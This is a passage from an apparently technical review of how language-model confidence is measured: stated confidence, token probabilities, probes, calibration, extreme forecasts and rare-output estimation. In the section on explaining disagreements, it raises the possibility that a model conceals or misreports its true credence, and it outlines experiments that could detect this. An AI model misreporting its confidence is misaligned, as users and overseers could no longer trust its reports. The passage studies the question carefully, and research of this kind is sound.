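One reading can be converted into another only if both measure the same quantity on different scales. Across five small models, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the average token probability on the same questions. That gap could be a difference in scale, or the two readings could measure quantities that have little in common. Comparing averages can't distinguish these possibilities, but comparing how the questions rank on each reading can help.

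Suppose a model has credences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 in three claims. A channel that doubles every log-odds gives readings of 0.69, 0.94 and 0.997, and one that halves them gives 0.55, 0.67 and 0.81. The readings for the second claim differ by 27 points, but both channels put the claims in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement in order, and is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. A correlation well below 1 means at least one channel reflects something besides the shared credence, either different information or noise.

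Noise alone can lower a correlation a good deal. If two channels measure the same quantity with independent random errors, then, for an ordinary correlation,

correlation between channels = √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A channel's reliability is the correlation between two readings of the same cases by the same method. Two channels that measure exactly the same thing, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, would correlate at only 0.63. Noise alone would lower that correlation to 0.1 only if the channels were far less reliable.

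If a channel gives nearly the same number every time, its ranking of items is also hard to compare with another channel's. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven open models 524 trivia questions. On average, 92% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, and token probabilities hardly predicted them (the median R² was 0.06). This is weak evidence that the two channels carry different information, because the stated numbers varied too little for anything to predict them well. However, the models did hold information that their stated confidences left out. In the study that trained a Gemma model to state its consistency, Cacioli reports that probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same items on which stated confidence was close to chance.

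### A three-channel audit

Ghosh and colleagues set their hypotheses and pass rules before running the comparison of stated confidence, probes and sample agreement described earlier. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 questions. Three sets tested recall: facts about popular subjects, facts about obscure ones, and deliberately difficult short questions. The other three contained grade-school word problems, easier competition mathematics, and harder competition mathematics.

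For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They used probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, to predict whether the answers would differ more than was typical for that model and question set. The audit doesn't test token probabilities read directly, because agreement among samples combines all wordings of an answer and all the reasoning that leads to it.

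The models gave their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned nothing. If the three formats had measured one stable quantity, their rank correlations should have reached 0.60, the minimum the researchers had set.

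| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and phrase | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Phrase and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The models' choices to pass often contradicted their stated confidence. With probability p of being right, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so answering is better than passing whenever p is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more on 13,121 of 15,000 questions, but passed on 27% of those. A model that acted on a credence of 0.9 would have answered all of them, for an expected 0.7 points each.

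The crowding of numbers above 90 partly explains the weak correlations, but not the negative one, whose 95% interval runs from −0.111 to −0.030. Random noise doesn't explain it either, because noise pulls correlations toward zero without reversing their sign. Pooling results across models might explain it. If the models that write the highest numbers also pass most often, the pooled correlation can be negative even when the two formats agree within each model.

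Raw stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.086 with probe outputs, and Ghosh and colleagues describe it as nearly uncorrelated with sample agreement too. Probe outputs correlated moderately with sample agreement in most combinations of model and question set, as expected, since the probes were trained to predict that agreement.

When the researchers calibrated the readings separately for each combination, the pooled correlation between stated confidence and probes rose from 0.086 to 0.83. Most of that increase came from differences in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 10% of one question set right and 60% of another, and two readings are just random numbers. Calibration converts both readings to about 0.1 on the first set and 0.6 on the second. They are now almost perfectly correlated across the two sets because both reflect which set is harder, but neither contains any information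 about individual questions.

Calibration also explains why the channels had similar expected calibration errors. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that sample agreement would have the lowest error and stated confidence the highest. On the pooled test questions, the errors were 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for probes and 0.043 for agreement, too close to tell apart. Maps fitted to outcomes would give almost any channels similar errors, because they convert even an uninformative channel's scores to the base rate.

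Stated confidence achieved 16% of the maximum possible resolution on the 842 questions with all three readings, compared with 25% for probes and 31% for sample agreement. The models had written numbers above 90 for most questions, but after calibration their stated confidence never rose above 0.5 in 9 of the 10 combinations of model and question set behind these figures. This made the models look too modest, with cases of low stated confidence and high agreement outnumbering the reverse by 86 to 9.

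On recall questions, the probes first predicted disagreement reliably at 7% of the network's depth on average, compared with 28% on reasoning questions. But a simple classifier that saw only which words the question contained matched or beat these early probes in 9 of the 11 recall combinations. As in the experiments by Ashuach and colleagues, the early probes may have recognized the kind of question without detecting any doubt about the particular fact. Later layers probably contain more information than this, because the probe at its best layer beat the word classifier in all 11 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. However, picking the best of 21 depths gives the probe an advantage.

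These results all come from one family of small models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and token probabilities in four larger models, including GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters. Those correlations are clearly above zero but low for two measures of the same quantity.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

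A reading can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right and still be a good guide to what the model will do with it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured both on the same questions:

1. The model answers a question. On multiple-choice questions, the token reading is the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling.
2. In a separate prompt, the model sees its answer and states its confidence.
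3. In another prompt, the model sees its answer again and either gives it to a user or abstains. The earlier prompts don't mention this choice.

For each reading, Kumaran subtracted the AUROC for correctness from the AUROC for abstention. Across eight models, stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness, by 0.16 on average. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities predicted both about equally well, with an average difference of 0.02. They also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

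Part of the 0.16 could be automatic. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, that confidence predicts abstention perfectly, but it predicts correctness only as well as the model's evidence allows. Kumaran therefore removed from each reading whatever the other could explain and tested what was left. These are the medians for the models that didn't reason first:

| Reading | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention |
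|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without what token probabilities explain | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities, without what stated confidence explains | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses the model's readiness to commit to an answer and isn't just a noisy estimate of correctness. The results fit that view, but they also fit the view that stated confidence reports a fallible credence. Suppose a model's credence combines good evidence with mistakes unrelated to the truth, and the model both states that credence and acts on it. Removing the good evidence would leave the mistakes, which would predict abstention but not correctness. Stated confidence would then be a better measure of what the model believes than token probability, even though token probability would better predict whether the model is right. The last two prompts also both show the model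 its "previous answer", and this similarity may have strengthened the link between stated confidence and abstention.

Stated confidence was again the better predictor of abstention in four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. It led in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Token probabilities did not keep their advantage in predicting correctness. Little uncertainty remains in the final answer's tokens by the end of a chain of reasoning, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in 4 of the 7 combinations where Kumaran could compare the two.

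Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed a similar split. Right after the answer, a probe predicted the later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, like the accuracy and confidence directions that Miao and Ungar found. A probe on these activations could therefore agree with either stated confidence or token probabilities, depending on which label it was trained to predict.

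*Causal Evidence* went further and changed the activations. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain, and steered its activations along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases. The abstention rate was 66.5% under the strongest steering toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

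This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention and weaker evidence that it represents a belief about being right. The researchers defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so steering toward high confidence should reduce abstention almost by definition. As the model went from answering a third of the questions to nearly all of them, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If its abstentions had closely followed its chance of being right, the additional answers should have been much less accurate than the rest.

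The prediction experiments avoid this problem because the researchers took both confidence readings before offering the option to abstain. In all four models, each reading helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for the other.

### Corrupted working

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* reports a disagreement between a probe and everything in the model's output. The researchers gave five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some versions, they replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1, multiplying by 10 or confusing hours with minutes, and had the model continue from there.

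Linear probes distinguished corrupted working from clean working with AUROCs above 0.98. For kinds of error missing from their training data, their AUROCs were still above 0.91, so they hadn't simply memorized what each kind of error looks like. The best measure based on token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. When asked for a confidence score, the models used almost only the two ends of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. The models that didn't reason at length never hedged in their replies.

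The same probes could not predict which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53), which counts against the suggestion in the paper's title that the models knew their answers were wrong and didn't admit it. The probes had learned to detect that an earlier step looked wrong, while the stated confidence was about a different proposition. The failure test is also imprecise, because the models got only 23% to 31% of the clean problems right and, in most models, the corruption lowered accuracy by just a few points, so it spoiled few answers.

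Removing the corruption didn't help much either. In one intervention, the model redid the previous step whenever the probe raised an alarm. Alarms fell from nearly all corrupted problems to between 32% and 39% of them, but accuracy didn't rise to match. A probe like this is useful for finding bad steps in a calculation, but its output shouldn't replace a low stated confidence in the final answer.

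### Explaining a disagreement

Two readings of the same case can disagree for at least five reasons, and each predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Different target: the channels measure different things, or the same thing at different moments | Each reading predicts its own target better than the other reading does |
| Distortion: one channel stretches or shifts the credence | A single increasing conversion map removes the disagreement on new cases |
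| Noise: a reading varies at random | Averaging repeated readings raises the correlation between channels |
| Learned manner of speaking: training taught the model to sound sure | Stated confidence barely moves between good and bad answers, while the other readings do |
| Concealment: the model misreports a credence that it acts on | The gap opens only when an accurate report would work against something the model is pursuing |

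The results on abstention and corrupted working mainly suggest that the readings measure different things. *Causal Evidence* reports a clear case of distortion, from an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold. When its calibrated token probability was 80%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 46%. It behaved as if its confidence were 46% rather than 80%, although higher token probabilities still made it more likely to answer.

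Random noise seems to be small when the prompt stays the same. When Kim and Kang gave models their own answers back and asked for the confidence again, the figure changed by at most 0.022 in any combination of model and dataset. Most of the variation therefore comes from the wording of the request, as it does for token probabilities. Averaging over several wordings can reduce this variation, but repeating one prompt won't. If readings from k wordings correlate with each other at r, the reliability of their average is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 3 wordings if they correlate at 0.6 and 12 if they correlate at 0.25.

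Kim and Kang also had models rate answers they hadn't generated. Stated confidence barely differed between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, as expected if it is a learned manner of speaking. However, models stated more confidence in their own wrong answers than in other wrong answers, as expected if they believed their mistakes. Distinguishing between these explanations would require token probabilities and probe readings for the same supplied answers.

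Concealment is the hardest to establish. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test for part of it in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They then predicted the true diagnosis, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. If the stated probability contained all the model's information about the diagnosis, adding the decision should not improve the prediction. It did improve the prediction in four medical settings, though only a little for the strongest models.

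A model that fails this test has information that its stated probability lacks, but the test doesn't show whether the model is concealing it, since rounding or noise in the stated number would also cause a failure. A model that exaggerated every probability by the same rule would pass, because anyone could recover the original from the stated figure. To detect concealment, an experiment would have to vary the stakes while keeping the cases the same, for instance by telling the model in half of them that a low number will cause the user to discard its work. None of these experiments did that, so none is evidence that a model was hiding its confidence.

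### Is there a single credence behind the readings?

Some researchers go further and argue from such disagreements that if no single number accounts for a model's responses, the model has no credence to measure, only separate habits of responding to separate prompts. The point of attributing a credence to someone is to explain with one number what they say, which bets they take and how they act. Language models, however, can make contradictory choices when the same problem is framed differently, act against the probabilities they state and violate the rules of probability.

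Disagreement between the methods isn't enough to show that there is nothing to measure. As Keeling and Street point out, the usual methods could fail to track credences that exist. People also give inconsistent probabilities, and we don't usually conclude that they have no degrees of belief. But it is fair to ask for evidence that one number can predict a model's varied responses.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 separate prompts to elicit probabilities, ratings, decisions or bets. Some of the decision prompts were equivalent for a rational agent. For example, an agent that treats a missed case as twice as bad as a false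 alarm should act whenever the probability exceeds one third.

Their model assigns each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds that the language model says yes are

ln odds(yes) = α + β × ln(z/(1 − z))

Each prompt has its own α and β, so prompts can differ in scale and in how much z matters. The restriction to a straight line matters because, with flexible enough functions, a single number could encode any pattern of answers. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

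For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. The predictions also remained accurate for kinds of prompt and areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. Their answers sometimes reflected a shared number, but on scales that differed between prompts. The failures that Ghosh and colleagues found may therefore be partly specific to small models.

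The result is good evidence against the claim that strong models have only separate habits. It doesn't show that they store a credence and use it to answer, because answers can also agree by being accurate. Two competent doctors would largely agree on which patients are at risk, and a formula like this one could predict one doctor's decisions from the other's estimates. A stricter test would check whether a model's own answers predict its other answers better than a different model's answers do.

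All 16 prompts also produced text, so the result covers what models say and decide but not token probabilities or probes. *Causal Evidence* provides the closest evidence on those, in an analysis of Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered. These activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in token probabilities. Once they were included, neither reading helped to predict the other. The researchers infer that both readings are partial views of a richer internal state. That state could still contain two quantities, such as the strength of the evidence and the readiness to commit, since thousands of activations can easily hold two numbers.

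A model's credence in a single claim can change while it works. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, continued from that point in separate copies, and found that its beliefs had shifted meaningfully during the reasoning. A probe on the prompt, a token probability in the answer and a confidence stated afterward are taken at three different moments, so all three could be accurate and still disagree. A fair comparison would take them at the same point in the text, or at least check how much the model's answers change between the points where they were taken.

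## How far can a reading near 0 or 1 be trusted?

A reading of 0.98 implies an error rate of 1 in 50, while 0.999 implies 1 in 1,000. None of the three channels is usually accurate enough to support that distinction, and collecting graded cases helps less than one might hope. Without unusually strong evidence, a reading below 0.01 or above 0.99 means little more than "under 1%" or "over 99%", and sometimes it doesn't support even that claim.

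### Where each channel runs out

A model that states whole percentages can express any credence below 1.5% only as 0% or 1%. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, uses a prompt that also rules out 0 and 1 unless an outcome is truly impossible or certain. This is sensible when confident errors do serious harm, but a model that follows it in whole percentages has to write 1% for every outcome it considers possible but less than 1.5% likely. If it also rounds a little carelessly, "1%" can stand for anything from one in fifty to one in a million. Asking for more decimals gives the model more numbers to choose from but doesn't guarantee that it chooses them for good reasons. It may write "one in a million" only because people use the phrase loosely for unlikely things in the text it learned from.

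A language model can give a token an arbitrarily small probability, but many services return only the most likely tokens. Suppose a service lists 20 tokens, the last with a probability of 0.00005, and "False" isn't among them. The probability of "False" is then somewhere between 0 and 0.00005, and recording it as 0 would make its log-odds minus infinity. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, treats such probabilities as unknown and applies the conversion map to the whole range of possible values. For example, a service might return 0.55 and 0.25 for two of four states, leaving 0.20 to be split in some unknown way between the other two. Two possible splits can differ by up to 0.40 in total, so if the map stretches differences by a factor of at most 1.5, the converted answers can differ by up to 0.60.

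Rounding can cause a similar problem. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which has no number between 0.9961 and 1, so a probability of 0.999 is rounded to exactly 1. Storing the logarithm of the probability avoids this.

Even an exact token probability may reflect the training text more than the fact when it is very small. If one in 500 answer keys in the training text has a misprint, an ideal predictor of that text gives wrong answers a probability of about 0.002, however well established the right answer is. Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect, moving the favored answer's probability toward 1 without changing the model's credence.

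A probe's limit comes from mistakes in its labels. If p is the probability that a sentence is true and a share ε of the labels are wrong at random, the probability that the sentence carries the label "true" is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

A probe learns to predict q, because it sees only the labels. With 1% of the labels wrong, q can't go below 0.01 or above 0.99:

| Probability that the sentence is true | Probability of the label "true" |
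|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8920 |
| 0.99 | 0.9802 |
| 0.999 | 0.9890 |
| 0.999999 | 0.9900 |

The weighted sum in a logistic probe is unbounded, so the probe can output 0.9999 for an unusually clear sentence even when some of its training labels are wrong. But the training data don't support that figure, and it would be overconfident when measured on a test set with the same share of wrong labels.

Solving for p gives p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which could undo the effect, but only with a very precise estimate of the label error rate ε. An output of q = 0.989 converts to 0.999 if 1% of the labels are wrong, to 0.997 if 0.8% are wrong, and to an impossible 1.001 if 1.2% are wrong.

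### Why graded cases run short

Near 0 and 1, a conversion map has almost no errors to learn from. Suppose a researcher checks n independent claims that all had readings around 0.999 and finds that every one is true. If the real error rate were e, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound on e is the value that makes this chance 0.05:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

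With 300 clean cases, the bound is still about 1%. Ruling out smaller error rates takes far more:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A single error among the 300 raises the upper bound on the error rate to 1.6%. Only claims with extreme readings count toward the 300, so if one claim in twenty gets such a reading, reaching that number means grading 6,000 claims. In a real example from Dixon, a method that succeeded in 400 of 400 simulations gets a lower limit of only 0.990 on its success rate. The grading also has to be nearly perfect. An answer key with one mistake per thousand entries would produce about 3,000 apparent errors in 3 million cases, which would hide any real ones.

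The same limits apply to confidence estimated by sampling. If a model gives the same answer in all 50 attempts, the probability of a different answer could still be almost 6%.

The alternative is to fit a straight line to ordinary readings and extend it. A small error in the slope then has a much larger effect at the extremes. A slope of 0.8 instead of 1 turns a reading of 0.20 into 0.25, but it turns one in a million into 16 in a million. In the earlier example of Platt scaling, 1,000 graded claims left the slope between 0.89 and 1.11. For a reading of one in a million, those slopes give probabilities from 1 in 220,000 to 1 in 4.6 million. Even that range assumes that the line stays straight so far out, which can't be checked using claims with readings in the middle.

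*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) recalibrates a set of forecasts that don't use a language model, as a comparison for a hybrid system. It keeps every probability at least one in a million away from 0 and 1 before taking log-odds, and it doesn't recalibrate until at least 150 outcomes are known. That minimum is reasonable for the middle of the scale but less adequate at the ends, where 150 cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate of 2%.

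The Brier score can hide the problem because it barely changes when readings differ this close to certainty. If a group of claims is true 99.9% of the time, reading them at 0.995 instead of 0.999 raises the expected Brier score by only 0.000016 but the expected log score by 30%. Fitting or choosing a conversion map by Brier score therefore leaves its behavior near 0 and 1 almost arbitrary.

Yes-or-no questions can also hide errors in the tails of a forecast. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested forecasts of quantities that grow ever faster and may suddenly change course, as in epidemics and hyperinflation. More capable models gave worse forecasts of the full range of outcomes, in simulations and on real data about COVID-19, measles, housing markets and hyperinflation. But when the researchers scored the same outputs only on whether the quantity would pass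 a single threshold, the more capable models scored better. For instance, two forecasters who both give a 90% chance of more than 10,000 cases get the same score on that question, even if one puts the chance of fewer than 100 cases at 1% and the other at one in a million.

### People who are almost certain

Models learned to express confidence from human writing, and people are poor at judging extreme probabilities. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, then asked for the odds that each choice was right. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were wrong more than one time in ten. At a million to one, they were still wrong about one time in fifteen. They were also willing to stake money on their judgments, so they weren't just being careless with large numbers. Correcting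 odds of a million to one to match the observed frequency requires multiplying the log-odds by only about 0.2.

One explanation is that people's internal scale has ends. In the bounded log-odds model, which Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, a person first converts a probability to log-odds and then cuts off anything outside a fixed interval:

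Γ(p) = min(max(ln(p/(1 − p)), Δ⁻), Δ⁺)

Here Δ⁻ and Δ⁺ are the lower and upper limits. The result then moves toward an anchor value, most strongly for probabilities near 0.5, and picks up random noise. If the limits were −4 and 4, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999999 would both end up with log-odds of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.982, and no conversion map could recover the difference between them.

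Tong and colleagues propose a model without a cutoff, in which people combine a noisy internal signal of each probability with what they expect to see. The signal is most precise near 0 and 1, so people distinguish 0.01 from 0.02 more easily than 0.50 from 0.51. This model fit better than the bounded log-odds model on data from 86 people who judged the percentage of dots of one color in an array. But the fits represent the scale from 0 to 1 with 200 points, about 0.005 apart, so they can't show how people treat probabilities of one in a thousand or smaller.

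A language model's internal scale of confidence may itself have upper and lower limits. A researcher could test for an upper limit with problems whose correct posterior probabilities are 0.99, 0.9999 and 0.999999. If the readings stop rising, either the model doesn't represent the differences or the method used to read its beliefs can't detect them.

### Forecasts below 10% and above 90%

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi and found that extreme forecasts were common enough to help explain why the models differed in Brier score and market return. But most published results group all forecasts above 90% together, so they can't show whether a forecast of 99.9% is better supported than one of 95%.

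*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes" and told the models to be calibrated. When Claude Opus 4.5 gave an event less than a 10% chance, its forecasts averaged 5%, but the events happened 19% of the time (7 of 36). When it gave an event more than a 90% chance, its forecasts averaged 95%, but the events happened 70% of the time (14 of 20). Both groups are small, but the 95% intervals for how often the events happened (about 10% to 35% and 48% to 85%) do not include the average forecasts.

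The figures for GPT-5.2 look far worse but are probably misleading. It gave 104 events a probability above 90%, and only 34% of them happened. But only one of its 300 forecasts was below 50%, even though most of the events did not happen. It seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer, "yes" or "no", instead of the probability of "yes". Nel's other measure avoids this confusion by taking the share of answers given with over 90% confidence that were wrong. That share was 28% for GPT-5.2 and ranged from 15% to 32% across the five models, compared with under 10% for a calibrated model.

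*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models' forecasts below 10% were decently calibrated, while events that Qwen-32B forecast as almost certain happened about half the time. This may be because most events in forecasting questions don't happen, so a low forecast can be right without much insight.

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (November 2026) gives an example of a model whose extreme answers were unreliable. The study tested several models' estimates of the probability that Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 it would have scored by always giving the base rate. Platt scaling improved the score to 0.148, so the answers did contain useful information about which trials would finish.

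Some of these extreme forecasts were unstable. On 150 trials that each model judged six times, 21% of DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0 and 100 from one run to another. A typical DeepSeek forecast moved by only about 2 percentage points, as with the other models, so a summary of typical variation would have missed these jumps. Asking the same question several times is an easy way to detect them, since a model that answers 100 four times and 0 twice is not certain.

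A simpler remedy is to cap forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews tournaments for forecasting bots on the platform Metaculus. Among the prize-winning bots in one season, those that capped their forecasts at a minimum and maximum tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). Bots that cap may also be better in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that capping helped. But under the log score, lowering a forecast from 0.9999 to 0.99 reduces the score by only 0.01 when the event happens and raises it by 4.6 when it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about 1 in 460 such forecasts are wrong, and every result above suggests a much higher rate.

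These findings may not carry over to the newest models. In the satellite-data test described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 rarely stated a confidence of 0.9 or more and was always right when it did.

### Almost certain of the wrong state

A forecast's outcome shows only whether the event happened. Dixon's artificial cases have exact posteriors, so we can measure how far an extreme token probability is from the right value. In one case, a market could be in a favorable, weakening or severely stressed state, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The evidence was strong earnings, tight credit spreads, normal funding conditions, expanding activity and elevated volatility. Two small OpenAI models had to reply with the code for one state.

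| State | Exact posterior | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini, converted | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 0.941 | 0.026 | 0.805 | 0.003 | 0.770 |
| Weakening | 0.059 | 0.974 | 0.194 | 0.997 | 0.229 |
| Severe stress | 0.00008 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 | 0.0000 | 0.0009 |

Both models gave nearly all the probability to a state whose exact posterior was 6%. Dixon points out that two of the five pieces of evidence, normal funding and elevated volatility, matched the description of the weakening state word for word. The models apparently chose the code based on that match, whereas the exact posterior combines all five pieces with the prior.

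The conversion map, fitted on other cases, made the favorable state the most probable again by correcting for these models' tendency to choose the weakening state too often. But its only input was the token probabilities, and once those are close to 0 and 1, quite different cases look alike. Dixon notes that the map can't recreate information the readings no longer contain. The effect of this loss is visible in the rarest state, whose converted probability was about ten times too high for both models.

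### When the method itself may be wrong

Even a reading with no rounding, no label errors and millions of test cases comes from a procedure that may have a flaw nobody has noticed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explored this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety of particle colliders as their main case. If X is the feared event and A means that the argument about its probability is sound, then

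P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term can't be negative, so P(X) is at least P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a careful calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand such calculations has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then at least 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion would barely change the overall probability. Only a better check for flaws, or better knowledge of the chance of disaster if there is one, would improve the estimate.

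If a method of reading a model's beliefs goes badly wrong in a share δ of cases, and half the claims it reads as nearly certain in those cases are false, its error rate is at least δ/2. After 300 cases without a failure, δ could still be as high as 1%, so that record can't justify a confidence above about 0.995. Justifying 0.999999 would require showing that δ is below two in a million, which would take about 1.5 million cases without a failure.

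Bot makers at Metaculus repeatedly reported that their bots mistook an open question for a settled one and submitted a near-certain forecast. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error. Neither mistake depends much on how hard the question is, so a map fitted on difficulty and past confidence would not predict either.

Some probabilities should still be far below 1%. If a lottery ticket's chance of winning is calculated as one in ten million, it is probably still tiny even if someone miscounted the tickets. A universal floor of, say, 1% would also break the rules of probability, because the probabilities of 1,000 mutually exclusive outcomes would add up to at least 10, when they can total at most 1. So P(X | not A) has to come from what one would believe without the argument, and for most specific, arbitrary claims that is already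 a very small number.

Independent lines of evidence can also justify trusting a reading closer to 0 or 1. If two lines of evidence each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Token probabilities, probe readings and stated confidence from the same model are rarely independent in this way, because a model that misreads the question will give misleading results on all three.

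The argument limits what an observer may conclude about the world, but it doesn't limit the model's credence. A reading of 0.999999 could accurately measure that credence and still be poor evidence that the claim is true, as with the popular misconception discussed earlier.

### The chance of a rare output

A model's credence in a rare event is different from the chance that it will produce a rare output. A model may have a credence of one in a million that a large asteroid will hit the Earth next year, and still write about an asteroid one time in fifty when a user asks for a disaster story. It may be sure that bleach is poisonous, and still recommend drinking it in one of every ten million replies. The chance of an output is a frequency, so researchers can check an estimate of it by running the model often enough. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event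 Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so even a failure with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times a day.

If the rare output is one exact string, multiplying its token probabilities gives its probability. Usually the event covers a huge number of strings ("any toxic continuation") or depends on which inputs users send. The direct approach is to sample and count. With n samples and a true probability p, the typical relative error is about 1/√(np), so measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million samples. Three kinds of method are designed to improve on this.

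**Importance sampling** draws from a different distribution that makes the event common, called the proposal, and corrects for the exaggeration. If P(x) is the probability of x under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the proposal, the estimate from N samples is

(1/N) × Σ P(x)/Q(x), over the samples in which the event occurs

For example, if a proposal makes the event happen in a tenth of the samples, and those samples are on average 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution, the estimate is one in a million. If the proposal misses some of the ways the event can happen, the estimate is usually too low, with no sign that anything is wrong.

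**Activation-space extrapolation** avoids searching through text. One version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that favors the target token and a remainder. It combines every part with every remainder, so 1,000 recorded activations produce a million artificial ones, and counts how often the target token gets the highest logit. This treats the two parts as independent, but the method removes only the correlation between them.

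**Splitting methods** break one rare event into a series of less rare ones. The researcher starts with many candidates, keeps those closest to producing the event, copies them, varies the copies and repeats. If half survive each of 20 rounds, the estimated probability of the event is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Weighted ensembles apply a related idea to text while the model is writing it.

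*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the first two kinds of method with a new splitting method that works on activations. It used a benchmark by Wu and Hilton, in which the event is that a given token gets the highest logit on a random input. The models had only one, two or four layers, so it was possible to run about 4.3 billion inputs and count how often each event occurred. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to 1 in 100,000. The count is rough at the low end, since an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times.

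For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Activation-space extrapolation never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method was closest to the true probabilities on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. It relies on a distribution fitted to the activations, and it sometimes severely underestimated the probability when the tails of that distribution were wrong.

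Which method comes out ahead depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability q and an estimate p is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

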